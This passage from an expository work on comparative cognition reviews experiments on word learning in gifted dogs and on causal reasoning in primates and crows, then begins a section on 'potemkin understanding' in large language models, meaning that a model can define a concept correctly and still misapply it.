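The researchers had to rely on owners' memories to find out how the dogs had learned. Of the 35 owners who filled in a questionnaire, 26 said they began teaching names on purpose only after noticing the dog already knew several. Few were professional trainers, and no household had two gifted dogs. Three owners later adopted puppies and, at the researchers' request, tried to teach them names in the same way. The owners reported that none of the puppies built up a vocabulary.

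This counts against the idea that a skilled owner can produce such a dog at will, but it doesn't show that the dogs are born different. Juliane Kaminski, who led the study of Rico, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*These clever dogs rival toddlers when it comes to learning words*, 2026) that dogs which learn labels seem more curious and focused than others. She added that nobody knows whether they start out as better learners or become better by getting used to fetching things on request.

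Owners also decide which dogs the researchers see. An applicant had to read English, handle video software and feel confident enough to film the dog being tested. A dog whose owner never named its toys would not be included. The 41 dogs can therefore show what gifted dogs can do, but not how common they are. Some dogs also take part in more than one study. Max, Nalani and Squall from the 2021 experiment appear in another in 2026, so two studies of ten dogs each may involve far fewer than twenty animals.

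### What this means for border collies

All seven dogs that learned names in the 2021 experiment were border collies. So were 23 of the 41 dogs in the later search, and another four were border collie crosses. These figures don't show that most border collies are gifted. Of the 34 beginners, 18 were border collies, all keen on toys, and 17 of those did not learn.

Among the beginners, one of the 18 border collies learned toy names, and none of the 16 other dogs did. This does not show that border collies have an advantage, because a dog picked at random from the group would be a border collie slightly more than half the time.

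The better evidence that border collies have an advantage is that the search found so many of them. Fugazza and colleagues suggest that centuries of breeding for work with people may have given herding dogs a predisposition to learn names. But owners of border collies may also be more likely to play fetching games, or to have read about Chaser and wondered about their own dog. The search also found two Pomeranians, a Pekingese and a Shih Tzu, which were not bred to herd. To measure the breed's advantage, researchers would need to know how many border collies lived in the households their appeal reached, or to teach names to many puppies of several breeds.

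For now, the claim that "border collies understand words" should be about individual dogs rather than the breed. A few border collies learn many labels quickly, and so do a few dogs of other breeds.

### What ordinary dogs may know

In *Investigating responses to object-labels in the domestic dog (Canis familiaris)*, Kőszegi, Fugazza and colleagues (2023) tested 20 dogs whose owners said that they could fetch at least two things by name. Each dog had to choose between two familiar objects from home. In some sessions, a panel stopped the owner from seeing the objects. The dogs did about equally well with and without the panel, so their owners were probably not cueing them.

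Only one dog, Demi, was reliably right when tested individually, fetching the correct object in 10 of 12 trials. Even that could be luck, because if all 20 dogs had been guessing, there would have been about a one in three chance that at least one would do as well. As a group, the dogs chose correctly about 59% of the time, and they still did better than chance when the researchers left Demi out.

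Eleven of the 20 dogs mostly fetched one favourite object, whatever the owner asked for. A dog that always brings the ball will be right half the time even if it knows both words, so its score doesn't show what it knows. Kőszegi and her colleagues suggest that ordinary dogs may form weak links between words and objects, which other habits easily override.

Brain recordings avoid this problem because the dog does not have to choose anything. In *Neural evidence for referential understanding of object words in dogs*, Boros, Magyari and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity through electrodes on the heads of 18 pet dogs. Each dog heard its owner name a toy and then saw either that toy or a different one. The brain's electrical response differed between the two cases from about 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the toy appeared. People's brains show a comparable effect, at a similar delay, when they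 see an object that doesn't match the word they have just heard. The difference was larger for words that owners said their dogs knew better, but it did not depend on how many words a dog knew.

This adds to the fetching tests because the word seems to have led the dogs to expect a particular object. If "ball" only triggered running off and grabbing the ball, a dog sitting still should react the same way whichever toy appeared next. The result fits the object depth and suggests that ordinary dogs may reach it for a few words.

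But association also produces expectations. A dog that hears its owner pick up the lead expects a walk, and it might well show a similar response if the owner then sat down, though nobody would call the sound of the lead a name for a walk. The recordings are evidence that a word calls an object to mind, but they do not show what else, if anything, the dog understands about the word.

### Learning names by overhearing

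At about 18 months, children can learn a word by listening to two adults talk about something. Shany Dror and her colleagues tested whether gifted dogs can do this too, in a study of ten dogs published in *Science* in January 2026. For one pair of new toys, the owner played with the dog and repeated the toys' names. For another pair, the owner and a second person passed each toy back and forth and talked about it while the dog watched from its bed or behind a child gate. The two people were not allowed to look at the dog or speak to it. According to *How dogs learn by overhearing*, an account from Dror's university, Vetmeduni in Vienna, the dogs were exposed to each name for a total of eight minutes, spread over several short sessions.

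A day or more later, the owners put the new toys among others in a different room and asked for one of the two by name. Orie's *Some super-smart dogs can pick up new words just by eavesdropping* describes two further experiments.

| Who heard the names | How they heard them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gifted dogs | The owner spoke to the dog and played with it | 7 learned |
| The same 10 dogs | The owner spoke to another person | 7 learned |
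| 8 gifted dogs, including 4 of the 10 | The owner named the toy after hiding it in a bucket | Most learned |
| 10 border collies that knew no toy names | The owner spoke to another person | No sign of learning |

Seven of the original ten dogs passed after being taught, and seven passed after overhearing. Six dogs passed both ways and two failed both. The equal scores do not show that overhearing works as well as teaching, because with only ten dogs, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

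Dror and her colleagues claim that the dogs learned "in a manner functionally similar" to young children. The claim is about what the dogs can do, not how they do it. Dror expects the underlying causes to differ, and compares the dogs and children to a bicycle and a car, which both carry people but are powered differently.

In this experiment, a dog could have succeeded with only association and an interest in what people were doing. It could see the toy while it heard the name, and two people were giving a lot of attention to something it wanted. The owner of Basket, a border collie from New York, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Basket followed the toy with her eyes and got frustrated. The conversations were also unusually helpful. In an example from KIOS's *These dogs can learn new words just by eavesdropping*, the speaker says "armadillo" four times in a few short sentences about a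 toy armadillo. Rochelle Newman, a language scientist at the University of Maryland, said this was not very different from how people normally talk to dogs, except that the speaker was talking to a person.

Still, unlike an ordinary fetching test, this one bears on Bloom's suspicion that a dog learns only a fetching routine. When the dogs overheard a toy's name, they had never fetched that toy or been rewarded for fetching it. If they had needed a separate routine for each toy, they should have failed at first. Yet Vetmeduni reports that on the first test trials they were right 100% of the time with overheard names and 80% with names they had learned directly. The dogs already knew to bring whatever their owners asked for. But to do this with an overheard name, a dog must have linked the name to the toy before linking it to any act of its own. This puts the dogs at the object depth with Chaser.

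Comparing the gifted dogs with the ten ordinary border collies does little to separate talent from practice, because either should make the gifted dogs do better. The ordinary dogs knew no toy names at the start, while the gifted dogs had played naming games for years and may have learned that unfamiliar words are worth listening to.

### When the toy is out of sight

In the bucket experiment, the dog saw the new toy before the owner dropped it into a bucket. The owner then talked about the toy by name while glancing down at the bucket. Most of the eight dogs learned the names anyway and still remembered them two weeks later. In *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them*, Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza (2024) tested five gifted dogs on 12 names two years after the dogs had learned them, and each dog remembered between three and nine.

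Dror takes the bucket result to mean that the dogs use social cues to work out what their owners are talking about. Their learning certainly took more than a word and a toy appearing together. The dogs also did better than the four border collies tested by Tempelmann and colleagues, which mostly failed to learn the names of toys in buckets. But the collies' task was much harder, because they had not seen the toys before the naming began and had to keep track of three buckets.

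In the newer version, the dog saw one toy go into one bucket, so when it heard the name, there was only one new toy the name could refer to. It could have linked the word to a recent memory of that toy without considering what the owner meant. The owner's glances may have helped only by keeping the dog interested in the bucket. Tempelmann and colleagues similarly suggested that the owner's gestures may only have drawn Paddy's attention to a place, and then to whatever came out of it.

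Experimenters could come closer to Baldwin's test with infants by using two buckets. The dog would watch one new toy go into each bucket. The owner would look into one bucket while saying a name, then take out the toy from the other bucket first.

### Knowing which name goes with which toy

The choices in the overhearing test included both new toys. A dog that could not tell two recent toys apart by name, as Bailey could not at first, would be right about half the time, well below 80% or 100%. Another experiment with gifted dogs had less clear results.

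In *Toy exploration in gifted word learner dogs and typical dogs*, Sommese, Miklósi and colleagues (2026) studied 10 gifted and 19 typical border collies. For two weeks, the owners played with four new toys, naming only two of them. At the end, these four toys lay on the floor with four others the dogs had encountered only briefly, and the owner asked for each named toy four times.

Two gifted dogs got all eight requests right, and five got exactly four right. The researchers count all ten gifted dogs as having learned the names, since a dog choosing at random among eight toys would average only one correct choice. But we would also expect four correct choices from a dog that had learned only one name, or that knew which two toys had names but confused them. The dogs' errors could separate these possibilities, but Sommese and her colleagues report only the totals. A dog that knew one name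 would be right every time for that toy, whereas a dog that confused the two would repeatedly bring each toy when asked for the other.

All 19 ordinary dogs scored zero, which is also strange, because choosing at random on eight trials each would have given them about 19 correct choices in total. They were evidently doing something else, such as going for the newest toys or not fetching at all. Earlier, when the owners stood still and let the dogs explore, both groups strongly preferred the newest toys. A dog that always picks the newest toy will score zero whether or not it knows the names of the older ones. The 2021 test is much better evidence that ordinary dogs don't learn names, because the two toys were equally familiar.

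Sommese and her colleagues mainly wanted to see whether naming a toy makes it more interesting to a dog, as naming an object does for infants. They found no sign of this in either group. But the gifted dogs carried toys to their owners more often than the other dogs did, even though the owners were ignoring them, and the toy was nearly always one of the newest.

The researchers cautiously suggest that the dogs may want to share their interest in a new object, somewhat as infants do when they point. Or the dogs may have learned over the years that a new toy leads to a good game. Either way, a dog that keeps bringing things to people will hear many names while it is paying attention to the right object. That could help explain why gifted dogs learn so fast, without requiring any deeper grasp of what a name is.

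### Words for what a toy does

Chaser's test with familiar balls did not settle whether a dog can reach the kind depth. In 2025, Claudia Fugazza and her colleagues tested whether gifted dogs could extend a word to new toys when the toys' looks would not help.

The dogs' owners taught them at home to associate "pull" with toys used for tug and "fetch" with toys used for throwing and retrieving. The toys in each group had no physical features in common, according to Popular Science's *Dogs can learn and remember how toys work*. The owners then tugged some new toys and threw others without saying "pull" or "fetch". When they later asked for a "pull" or a "fetch", the dogs picked the right kind of new toy more often than chance would predict, Refractor reports. Fugazza likens this to calling a hammer and a rock by the same name because people can use both to hit things.

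The dogs in this experiment could not have relied on size or texture, as Gable seemed to do with his dax. They also could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had applied the words to the new toys. In that respect, the experiment is the best evidence so far that a word a dog has learned can refer to a category of objects.

The dogs could still have chosen the right toys through associations with the games. Hearing "pull" may remind a dog of playing tug, which may remind it of the toys it has tugged. The dog would then need two associations, between the word and the game and between the game and the toy, but no idea of what a toy is for. Dogs are much better at learning words for actions than words for objects, so "pull" may mean something like "let's play tug" to them. A dog could bring a tug toy in response without using "pull" as the name of a kind of toy.

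Even this would be more flexible than a fixed routine, because the dog would have to use what it had learned in one game to choose a toy it had never heard named. People also sort many objects by what they have done with them. The difference is that a person can recognise a corkscrew she has never used by watching someone else open a bottle with it.

Experimenters could give a dog the same opportunity by having two people play tug with one new toy and throw another while the dog watched from behind a gate. The dog would never play with either toy before its owner asked for a "pull". If the word only reminded the dog of games it had played itself, it would have no reason to choose one toy over the other. On some days, the owner could also ask the dog to put the "pull" in a box, with no game ever following. A dog that took the word as an invitation to play should eventually lose interest, but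 one that took it as the name of a kind of toy could keep choosing correctly.

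## Hidden toys, trap tubes and water tubes: testing logic and cause without words

According to ancient writers, the Greek philosopher Chrysippus described a hunting dog that has lost sight of its prey and comes to where the path splits in three. The dog sniffs two of the paths, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing it. It seems to have reasoned that the prey took one of the three paths, took neither of the first two, and therefore must have taken the third.

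A dog that finds no scent on two of three paths and takes the third without sniffing may be reasoning by elimination, but it might also skip the last sniff because it is excited. Logicians call this reasoning a disjunctive syllogism, and its shortest form is "A or B; not A; so B". A dog that hears an unfamiliar word and fetches the only toy whose name it doesn't know may be reasoning in the same way, or it may just like new toys. Puzzles with hidden toys and food don't depend on understanding speech, and researchers have used them to test both logic and the grasp of physical causes, such as why food falls through a hole.

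### Three screens and an empty container

In *Distinguishing logic from association in the solution of an invisible displacement task*, Watson, Gergely and colleagues (2001) turned the problem of Chrysippus' dog into an experiment with dogs and children. The dog watches an experimenter put a toy in a container and move the container behind three screens, one after another. The experimenter then shows the dog the empty container, which suggests that the toy is behind one of the screens. The toy is actually in the experimenter's pocket, so the dog finds nothing behind the first two screens it tries.

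A dog that reasons and a dog that only associates would both go on to the last screen, so the researchers looked at how fast they went. A dog that reasons should speed up, because it would expect the toy behind each of the three screens with a chance of 1/3 at first, behind each of the other two with a chance of 1/2 after finding one empty, and behind the last with a chance of 1 after finding two empty. A dog that has only learned to associate screens with toys should slow down, because each empty screen is a small disappointment that weakens its habit of searching.

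The children tended to speed up on the way to the last screen. The dogs did not, and if anything they slowed down.

This is weaker evidence against logic in dogs than it looks. The dog has to remember which of the three screens it has checked, and it may lose track. It may also doubt that the toy is behind any of them, and it would be right, because the toy was in the experimenter's pocket. Suppose a dog thinks there is an even chance that the toy is not behind any of the screens. It should then put its chance of finding the toy at 1/6 at the first screen, 1/5 at the second and 1/4 at the third, so even a dog that reasons perfectly well would have little reason to run.

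The dogs' trouble is probably not that they forget about things they cannot see. The review *Now You See It, Now You Don't* reports that dogs can find an object after someone has moved the container hiding it, and that they remember its location for a considerable time.

### Why two cups are not enough

A simpler test uses two cups. The experimenter hides food in one behind a barrier, then shows the animal that one cup is empty and lets it choose. Some great apes, baboons, capuchins, lemurs, dogs, ravens and grey parrots have chosen the other cup, and most children do so before they are two.

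An animal can make this choice without any syllogism. Cognition and Culture's *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?* describes an argument by psychologists Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey that success with two cups does not show that a toddler represents "A or B". The toddler may think "maybe here" about one cup and "maybe there" about the other, without connecting the two thoughts. When the first cup turns out to be empty, she would then rule it out and go to the other without concluding that the other must be full.

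Mody and Carey separated these possibilities with four cups in two pairs. The experimenter hides one sticker in each pair, then shows that one of the four cups is empty. A child who only avoids the empty cup will choose among the other three, and so pick the empty cup's partner about a third of the time. A child who reasons "this cup or that one, not this one, so that one" knows that the partner must contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance. Children of three and over favoured the partner, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not. Stephen Ferrigno and his colleagues reported in 2021 that monkeys could also pass a test of this kind, so passing does not seem to require language. An animal could still learn over many trials to pick whatever stands next to the empty cup, so its first few choices are the most informative.

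Hiding games can also test how an animal weighs evidence. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and her colleagues reported in *Science* that chimpanzees choosing between two boxes often changed their choice when a later clue was stronger than the first, and tended to keep it when the later clue was weaker. A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would have switched in both cases.

### The trap tube

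To test whether animals understand physical causes, researchers have most often used a trap tube. This is a clear horizontal tube, open at both ends, with a hole in the floor halfway along and a closed container below the hole. The experimenter puts food in the tube to one side of the hole, and the animal can push a stick into either end. If it pushes from the end nearer the food, the food falls into the trap. If it pushes from the farther end, the stick passes over the hole and pushes the food out of the tube.

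In Visalberghi and Limongelli's *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys*, four capuchins that already knew how to push food out of an ordinary tube each had 140 tries with a trap tube. Three never did better than chance. The fourth, Rb, improved and got the food in 95% of her last 60 tries.

Rb might have understood that food falls through holes, or she might have learned to push from whichever end was farther from the food. This rule always works when the hole is in the middle of the tube. The researchers therefore gave her a tube with the hole nearer one end and put the food between the hole and the middle. Pushing from the farther end now sent the food into the hole.

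| Where the trap was | What the distance rule predicts | What understanding the trap predicts | Rb's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle | Success | Success | 95% |
| Towards one end | Failure | Success | 20% |

A monkey that was guessing would have got about half of the tries with the off-centre trap right. Rb got only 20% right, so she was following a rule that no longer worked in the new tube. We can learn more about how she solved the first tube from these failures than from her 95% success rate there.

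Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees*, found that two of five chimpanzees learned to avoid the trap. With the trap off centre, one made a single mistake and the other made three in 30 tries. Limongelli and her colleagues took this to rule out the distance rule and to favour an understanding of cause. But the chimpanzee that made one mistake made it on the first try, as an animal following the distance rule would, and may then have dropped the rule. The other got its first try right and its second wrong. Unless the experimenter reports the first tries separately, an animal that learns quickly can look like one that understood from the start.

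### The trap that no longer matters

Visalberghi and Limongelli also turned the tube upside down, so that the trap was above the food and nothing could fall into it. An animal that understood gravity would supposedly stop avoiding the trap. James Reaux and Daniel Povinelli, the sceptic about theory of mind in apes, used the same control with four chimpanzees. Only one of them, Megan, had learned to solve the ordinary tube. With the trap inverted, she still pushed from the end farther from the food in 39 of 40 tries. Reaux and Povinelli concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked. In *Folk Physics for Apes*, Povinelli argued more generally that chimpanzees notice which events go together but do not explain them by anything unobservable, such as gravity or force.

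The control assumes that anyone who understands the trap will push from either end once the trap is harmless. In 2005 Francisco Silva and his colleagues tested this assumption on ten students, who used a stick to push chocolates out of tubes. Every student avoided a working trap whenever possible. When the trap was inverted and the chocolate was nearer one end, they pushed from the end farther from the chocolate in 36 of 40 tries, nearly as often as Megan had, though they surely knew that chocolates fall.

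The students seem to have been saving effort, since pushing from the farther end moves the food a shorter distance. When the chocolate was exactly in the middle of a tube with harmless traps, they chose each end ten times out of 20. With the chocolate in the middle and a working trap near one end, all ten chose correctly, so they were not relying on distance alone.

Caution can produce the same behaviour. Silva and his colleagues showed 19 other students drawings of a trap table, on which the player uses a rake to drag food along one of two lanes. One lane had a hole where the food could not reach it, and the other had no hole. In each of two versions, at least 15 of the students chose the lane without a hole. They explained that this made losing the food less likely, which is a good reason for anyone unsure that the experimenter has left the hole harmless.

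So Megan's 39 tries don't show whether she understood the trap. Students and chimpanzees still differ, since the students avoided working traps from the first try, whereas chimpanzees that succeed at all have usually needed practice. But given the human results, we can't infer that an animal doesn't know why traps matter just because it avoids a harmless one, since even an animal that does know loses nothing by avoiding it.

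People do other things that would count against an animal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) describes experiments on overimitation, in which children copy every step of a demonstration, including steps that contribute nothing to the result. Researchers have found little good evidence that apes do this. These results would favour the apes if the question were who understands which steps are needed, but reports usually describe them as the apes' failure, because copying faithfully may help human culture accumulate. Horner and Whiten's *Learning from other's mistakes?* (2007) found that three- and four-year-olds also had difficulty with the trap tube, and that watching someone else's errors did not help them.

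### Pulling instead of pushing

Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, recount that apes did much better at the tube task when they could pull the food towards them, and that all of them succeeded in a version that needed no tool. These small changes don't teach an ape about gravity, so the earlier apes may have failed because the task demanded too much of their attention or self-control while they handled the stick.

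Parrots have failed most trap-tube tests, but the review *Recent developments in parrot cognition* suggests that habits such as always choosing one side may hide what the birds understand. Researchers have since built a trap table on which parrots use their beaks to push the food container.

A better-designed control has two traps in the same tube, one that catches food and one that looks similar but does not. An animal that avoids the harmless trap now loses its food, so overcaution can no longer be mistaken for misunderstanding. In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks* (2006), Seed, Tebbich and colleagues gave such a tube to eight rooks, members of the crow family that do not use tools in the wild. Seven quickly solved it. The researchers then changed the traps to see what the birds had learned. All seven coped with the first change of appearance, but only one solved the last two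 tubes, which shared no visual feature that a bird could have used to decide where to pull.

Success by one bird in seven is typical of such experiments and hard to interpret. She may have worked out the new tubes, but when several birds are tested on several tubes, one may also do well by luck or by finding a rule that the researchers missed. To find out, they would need to test her on more tubes.

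### Crows that avoid holes

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools in the wild, so they are good candidates for understanding how objects act on one another. In *Folk Physics for Crows?*, Taylor (2020) reviews the trap-tube experiments he and his colleagues ran in 2009. Six crows tried to pull meat out of a two-trap tube, and three learned to do it. The three crows still succeeded after the researchers removed cues unrelated to gravity, such as a blue rim around the hole.

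With the tube upside down, the crows did not prefer either end, so they passed the control that Megan failed. They then moved to a trap table, which looks quite different from a tube but also requires the animal to keep food away from a hole. All three crows solved it. Great apes have often failed to apply what they learned from tubes to tables.

To check whether crows simply dislike holes, the researchers gave the table to eight crows that had never used a trap tube. Each had 20 tries, and none did better than chance. Of the 14 crows that tried the table, only the three that had mastered the tube succeeded. They must have applied something they learned from the tube other than its appearance.

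But they all failed a variant of the tube with two holes, only one of which had a base and could catch the food. A crow that had learned "food will not cross a hole" could not use that rule to choose a side, because both sides had a hole, while a crow that understood why food is lost would look for the base. Taylor and his colleagues concluded that the crows had grasped a general relation between food and holes but had not inferred that gravity was the cause.

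This is a moderately deep grasp of the trap. It goes beyond the colour and shape of one tube and carries over to a new apparatus, but not to cases where the same cause operates through a different part. Habit might also explain the failure. These crows had spent up to 150 tries learning to keep food away from holes, and a strong habit can stop an animal noticing something new about holes. The tube with two holes would be a fairer test for a crow that had never been rewarded for avoiding holes, though such a crow might take a very long time to learn anything from it.

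### Raising water with stones

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a half-empty pitcher until the water is high enough to drink. Researchers have made this into a test in which food floats out of reach in a tube of water. The water rises by

rise = volume of the object under water / area of the tube

so a large object in a narrow tube raises it most. Few animals drop stones into water in the wild, which makes it easier to tell what they are learning during the test.

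Jelbert and colleagues trained six wild crows to drop stones onto a platform that collapsed and released food. They then gave the crows six tasks of 20 trials each. Two lost interest before the end.

| Choice | Crows | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| A tube of water, not a tube of sand | 6 | 76% |
| Objects that sink, not ones that float | 6 | 88% |
| Solid objects, not hollow ones of the same size and weight | 5 | 89% |
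| A narrow tube, not a wide one with water at the same height | 5 | 56% of first drops |
| A wide tube with high water, not a narrow one with low water | 4 | 87% |
| The outer tube with a hidden connection to the food's tube | 4 | 49% |

The crows clearly failed two tasks. In one, each rubber block raised the water by eight millimetres in a narrow tube but only two in a wide one, yet the crows did not seem to prefer the narrow tube. They could get the food from either tube, with about two drops in the narrow one or seven in the wide one. Jelbert and colleagues doubted that laziness explained this, since crows in earlier work had preferred large stones to small ones. In *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (2014), Logan, Jelbert and colleagues gave crows only four objects, enough to reach the food from the narrow tube but not from the wide one.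 Some of them now chose the narrow tube. The first crows may also have been able to learn the difference but had no need to.

The other failure was with the U-tube. The food floats in a central tube too narrow for stones, between two wider tubes. One of the wider tubes is connected to the central one under the table, so dropping a stone into that tube raises the food. The connection is hidden, but the wider tubes have differently coloured markings, so an animal could learn which colour works. Most eight-year-olds succeed, usually by learning the colour, though some guess that the tubes must be connected.

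Jelbert and colleagues suggest that the crows' failure may itself be evidence of understanding. An animal that merely repeated whatever brought food closer should have learned the U-tube about as easily as the other tasks. But a crow that expects stones to raise the water they fall into may be unable to learn that they raise the water in another tube. This interpretation treats both success and failure as evidence of understanding, so it needs independent support. Another explanation is that a crow leaning over one tube may not notice the food moving in another. Logan and her colleagues moved the tubes further apart to make them easier to distinguish, and one crow, Kitty, learned which to use. She failed another version in which she could see the connection between the tubes.

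### Did the crows understand, or learn as they went?

The crows rarely chose well from the start. In the task with different water levels, all four began by dropping at least three objects into the narrow tube, where the food was out of reach. They learned to avoid it by the sixth to eleventh trial. In *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, Ghirlanda and Lind (2017) reanalysed the published trials and found that many birds preferred the better object on the first trial and many improved with practice. Together, these two patterns could account for most of the birds' success.

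The 89% preference for solid objects among Jelbert's crows is weak evidence that they understand water. None of them picked a hollow object on its first trial, and two never dropped one at all, which could mean that they understood the problem before touching anything. But they had trained with stones, and solid objects are more like stones than hollow wire frames are. Logan and her colleagues tested this explanation by giving crows both kinds of object for the collapsing platform, where the two weighed the same and worked equally well. The crows still preferred the solid ones.

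Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018) pooled five articles on 28 birds in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm*. Earlier analyses had counted each trial as one chance to learn, but a bird might drop as many as 17 objects in a trial and could see after each drop whether the food had moved. When the researchers analyzed each drop separately, they found that birds learned from drops that brought the food closer and not from drops that did nothing. What the birds learned in one task did not help them in the next.

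A bird that understood displacement should also learn from its failures. If dropping a stone into the sand doesn't move the food, the bird has a reason to try the water. Chrysippus' dog reasons in the same way from the absence of a scent, but these birds apparently did not. They also treated each task as a new problem, while a person who knew why the stones worked would see the same problem each time.

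Defenders of the crows have an answer that predates these reanalyses. Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011), in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, found that crows quickly learned to choose objects that raised the water. They did not learn to use the same objects as arbitrary signs of where food was hidden, even though the objects had just helped them get food. If the crows learned only from pairing and reward, the two tasks should have been about equally easy. Some crows also discarded a useless object before seeing its effect on the water. In Jelbert's experiment, crows that picked up a floating object discarded it about two-thirds of the time.

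Hennefield and colleagues reply that animals come prepared to learn some links more easily than others. Rats, for example, readily connect a taste, but not a light, with later sickness, and researchers don't take this as evidence that rats understand poisoning. Crows may be similarly prepared to notice when their own actions move food. The test with arbitrary signs also involved searching rather than dropping stones, so the two tests differed in more than whether the link was causal. The argument from arbitrary signs shows that crows don't learn all links equally well, but not whether they know why any of them holds.

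Results from children make this harder to judge. Children aged seven and under also tend to learn the water tasks over several trials, while eight-year-olds usually get them right at once. The crows did about as well as five-year-olds in choosing water over sand when scored by the children's standard. This could mean that five-year-olds solve the task by trial and error, or equally that the crows reached a child's level of understanding, as people often describe it.

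### Same score, different errors

Many of these disputes began when researchers tested only whether an animal could solve a task, which Taylor, Bastos and colleagues call success testing. To design a signature test instead, an experimenter describes at least two processes that could lead to success, in enough detail to predict where each would fail, and then finds a task on which they would fail in different ways.

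Taylor's example is a platform that collapses when something hits it. In a 2009 experiment by Auguste von Bayern and her colleagues, crows learned to push the platform down with their beaks. When the researchers put it out of reach at the bottom of a tube, some crows dropped stones onto it without being trained to. The crows may have learned only that something has to touch the platform, even though their behavior looks like insight into force.

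Both ideas lead to success with stones, because every stone touches the platform and hits it hard enough. A very light object touches the platform without hitting it hard enough, so the two ideas lead to different results.

| What the crow can drop | A crow trying to make contact | A crow trying to apply force |
|---|---|---|
| Stones only | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Heavy objects and very light ones | Picks both equally often | Prefers the heavy ones |

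Von Bayern and her colleagues had already seen crows try to drop a feather down the tube. In 2016 Patrick Neilands and his colleagues gave crows heavy objects of one colour and light objects of another. None of the crows that solved the task preferred the heavy ones. Taylor calls this the weight inattention error, and it is what one would expect if the crows were trying to make contact.

A total score based only on whether the crow got food would have missed this, because a crow that picks at random will often drop something heavy, collapse the platform and get its food.

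Crows can detect weight but seem not to have used it when they dropped things on the platform, so the result does not show that they don't understand weight. Crows in a later experiment could tell how heavy objects were by watching them move in a breeze. Jelbert's crows also preferred heavy objects that sank to light ones that floated, although their training with stones may explain that. The difference between detecting weight and using it matters for measuring depth of understanding, because people also fail to use things they know.

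A signature can mislead if nobody has checked it on an agent whose way of solving the problem is already known. The inverted trap tube seemed to have an excellent signature, since an animal that did not understand the trap would go on avoiding it, but the students avoided it too. The best signatures are errors that leave the animal worse off. The off-centre tube that caught Rb gives a much better signature, because someone who understood the trap would have no reason to push the food into it 80% of the time.

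Povinelli doubts that even good tests can show that an animal thinks about hidden causes. In *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?* (Povinelli, 2020), he argues that any such thought depends on simpler perceptions of objects and events, so an animal with only those perceptions may behave just like one that also thinks about the cause. Povinelli and Henley (2020) make a related complaint about transfer tests. The new task must be similar enough to the old one for the animal to make sense of it, but different enough to force it to reason, and they argue that researchers have no principled way to tell when a task meets both requirements.

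The complaint about transfer tests is fair, because although the trap table looks different from the tube to us, a crow may see mainly food and a hole in both. But the wider argument, that no behaviour could ever be evidence of thinking about hidden causes, goes too far. It would mean we could not tell from behaviour that young children, or adults from another culture, think about hidden causes. Povinelli also demands more than a signature test needs to show. Such a test can show that crows try to make contact rather than apply force, whatever we call either of these.

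Taylor agrees with Povinelli that there is no evidence yet that New Caledonian crows reason about forces such as gravity. But he thinks it is too early to say that they cannot, partly because most experiments jump straight from visible causes to invisible ones. In one of his own experiments, crows watched a person go into a hide before a stick poked out of it, and they seemed to infer that the hidden person had moved the stick. He proposes a test with three steps that use almost the same apparatus. The animal would first have to infer that an object is hidden, then that a hidden agent or mechanism is causing an effect it can see, and finally that something like gravity is causing the effect. If a crow passed the first two steps and failed only at gravity, we would learn something about its grasp of causes, whereas a crow that failed at the first step might just be afraid of the apparatus.

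## Language models that define a concept and then misapply it

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how writing continues. Companies then train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Unlike a crow or a collie, it can explain concepts in words, often very well. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when researchers asked it to write in that scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme, and when they asked whether the words rhymed, it answered that they did not.

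The example comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025). They call such a failure a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. They think no person would give this combination of answers, so an exam that works for people may not work for a language model.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

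Teachers can trust the result of an exam that includes only a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. Let X be everything that bears on a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that may or may not be haiku. An interpretation f marks each item x in X as valid, f(x) = 1, or invalid, f(x) = 0. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that a human might hold. A keystone is a set S of items, with none to spare, for which

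if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets the whole keystone right must therefore have understood the concept, because every human misunderstanding gets at least one item wrong.

Suppose people made only two mistakes about haiku. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three short lines make a haiku.

| Interpretation | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-8-5 poem? | Is a 4-7-4 poem? |
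|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| Human mistake: the pattern is 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
| Human mistake: any three short lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Machine mistake: three lines, with seven syllables in the middle | Yes | No | Yes |

A teacher would need to ask only about the 5-8-5 poem, because the correct interpretation is the only human one that rejects it. This poem is therefore a keystone by itself. The machine in the last row also rejects it and passes the exam, but then accepts the 4-7-4 poem. This is potemkin understanding, in which a machine answers the whole keystone correctly but still has the wrong interpretation.

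Mancoridis and colleagues show that human keystones are valid for language models when F_l, the set of interpretations that models might hold, equals F_h, the set that people might hold. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a keystone would still work if models made only some of the mistakes that people make. It fails if models make even one new mistake that it does not catch.

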